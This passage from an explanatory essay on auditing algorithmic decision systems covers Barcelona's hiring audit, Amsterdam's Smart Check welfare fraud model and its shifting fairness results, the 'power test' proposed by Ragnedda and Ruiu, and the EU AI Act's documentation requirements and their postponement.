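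The gap in shortlisting rates between men and women narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. If both groups' rates had halved, the gap would have been about 3.3 points, so the process seems to have become more equal as well as more selective.

An audit of outcomes could have found the disparities by salary and contract by separating the vacancies, because these disparities are differences in selection rates. The paper nevertheless presents its results as evidence against audits like those under Local Law 144. Following the whole process was most useful for discovering who was absent, where women's share fell and which records the agency needed to start keeping. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, a company that carries out such audits, and so has a commercial interest in recommending more of them, but the missing search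 logs are a problem regardless.

Audits of whole systems are still uncommon. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) searched 4,259 documents on AI auditing collected by late 2024 and found only 58 that examined how a system's parts work together or how the system interacts with its surroundings. Nearly two thirds of the 58 proposed a method without applying an existing one. About a third concerned health care, and 12.1% concerned hiring.

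Davis and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where audits must be independent, follow a traceable procedure and test for a fault at the level where it arises. Testing components separately is not enough if the fault arises when they work together. They attribute the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, partly to failures of this kind. Boeing had changed the control software without adequate review, and pilots had not been trained to deal with the errors it caused. In Barcelona, a test of TalentClue alone would also have missed whatever the analysts did with its results.

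### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Barcelona's auditor had to reconstruct the process from old records, whereas Amsterdam tried to build checks into its new system for screening welfare applications before using it. At the time, caseworkers read each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records and visit people's homes. By the city's own figures, more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing.

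The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworkers' part of this process. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the city's written aims, which were to investigate fewer applicants, reject a larger share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform the caseworkers.

Amsterdam took unusual care with its welfare model, as Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts. The model used 15 inputs, such as a person's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. Developers chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace back to the inputs. The city consulted its data protection officer, the consultancy Deloitte and a council of benefit recipients and advocates. It tested both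 the model and the caseworkers for bias, and described the project in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms.

The specification still had weaknesses in its target and data. Developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had this label, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

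The city also had to choose a fairness criterion. It wanted each group to have the same share of people whom the model flagged wrongly, counting everyone in the group. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three other measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone (the city's criterion) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
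| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose its criterion because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. But the result also depends on how many people in each group have nothing to investigate:

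share of everyone wrongly flagged = false positive rate × share with nothing to investigate

By the table's figures, about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If the city had reduced the share of all non-Dutch applicants who were wrongly flagged to 13.7%, it would have met its criterion exactly. The false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would then have been 13.7 / 40.3, or 34%, still well above the 26% for Dutch applicants.

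The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, developers changed how much each past case counted during training. They gave applications from people with Western nationalities more weight if the application deserved investigation and less if it didn't, and did the reverse for everyone else. The gap between the two groups nearly disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% better than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny.

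The city then ran a live pilot from June to August 2023, with nearly 1,600 applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that warranted one. Lighthouse Reports also found that the correction had widened a gap the city had not examined, between full-time parents and other applicants.

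According to Lighthouse Reports, the threshold was probably too low because cases worth investigating were much more common in the training data than in real life. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though chance may have contributed. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. If it wrongly flagged women 22% more often, their rate would be 18.3%. A significance test comparing the two rates would then give z = 1.8, just below the usual cutoff of 1.96.

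In November 2023 the official in charge of social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. Staff had wanted about another year to improve it. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Because the city had carefully written down its aims and its fairness criterion, it could easily see within months that the model had missed them, and it stopped before using the system more widely. But the specification did not make the model fair, and meeting the criterion on one set of applications did not guarantee meeting it on the next.

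Stopping the pilot was reasonable because the model had failed on both fairness and efficiency. But stopping it also returned the work to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that going back to caseworkers was also a decision. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times.

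### Who may question the purpose?

Some of Smart Check's critics would have objected even if the pilot had succeeded. The Participation Council, a group of benefit recipients and advocates, asked the city in March 2022 to abandon the project. It argued that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it did not build a system to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

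Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the Participation Council with valuable input on the design. The city dropped some inputs, including age, after hearing from the council's members. But the Participation Council could only advise, and the city went ahead. The elected city council learned of the project in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. City council member Elisabeth IJmker said the officials were informing the council, not asking it to vote.

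Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, propose that audits deal with such matters explicitly. They warn that an audit can make a political choice look like a technical one, by testing how well a system pursues its target without asking who chose it. Their "power test" has four questions:

- Who defined the problem, and what alternatives did they consider?
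- Who controls the data, the model and the contracts?
- Who benefits, and who bears the cost of errors, delays and appeals?
- Who can contest a decision and obtain a correction?

The practical objection is that auditors rarely have a mandate to judge an organisation's purpose. Whoever pays for an audit usually sets its scope. The Barcelona audit's funding conditions, for example, restricted it to bias and fairness. Davis and colleagues observe that AI auditing developed without the clear mandates that exist in aviation. The democratic objection is that voters and their representatives should decide how strictly a city looks for welfare fraud, and a consultancy that overruled them would have no legitimacy.

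Both objections are right about the final judgement, but much of the power test is factual. An auditor can establish who chose the purpose, whether anyone compared it with alternatives, who objected, and whether those objections reached someone who could stop the project. In Amsterdam, the auditor could have reported that the main advisory body for benefit recipients opposed the system and that the elected council had not voted on it. The council could then have decided what to do.

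Ragnedda and Ruiu want to go further and let affected communities influence a system's objectives before anyone uses it. An auditor cannot grant that power, so it would have to come from legislation, a contract or the organisation itself. They suggest adding their questions to existing impact assessments and procurement reviews, which would avoid the need for a new regulator. Public bodies could also insist on access to documentation and independent testing before they sign a contract, which would have helped Barcelona Activa with TalentClue.

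### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will make some of the records in the audit table compulsory for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for hiring and for deciding who is eligible for public benefits, so the Act would probably cover a system like Smart Check. Under Articles 10 and 11 and Annex IV of the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider, usually the developer, has to document the following before the system goes on the market or into use:

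- **Purpose:** what the provider intends the system to do.
- **Design choices:** the system's general logic, what it optimises, the main choices and trade-offs, and the reasons and assumptions behind them, including assumptions about the people on whom organisations will use it.
- **Data:** where the training data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them. The provider must also consider what the data are supposed to measure and examine them for likely biases.

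These duties closely match the target and data rows of the table. If they had applied to the hospital software, its developers would have had to record both that it optimised for cost and that its purpose was to find patients with complex health needs. A regulator could have noticed the difference without testing the software. But the documentation is for regulators and approved assessors, not the public, and describing a purpose is easier than justifying it. Some organisations that use high-risk systems must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. Ragnedda and Ruiu note that the Act only encourages these organisations to involve the affected groups where appropriate.

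An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards meant to help providers comply are late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

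The amending law also simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized companies and for somewhat larger ones, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider who decides that a listed system is not high-risk must still document that assessment, and the authorities can ask to see it.

Another change should make bias testing easier. European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity, which auditors often need to compare groups. The AI Act originally gave only the providers of high-risk systems a special legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends that basis to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the providers and users of other AI systems, though only in exceptional cases where it is strictly necessary. An employer or a city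 could therefore use such data to test its own system without relying on the vendor.
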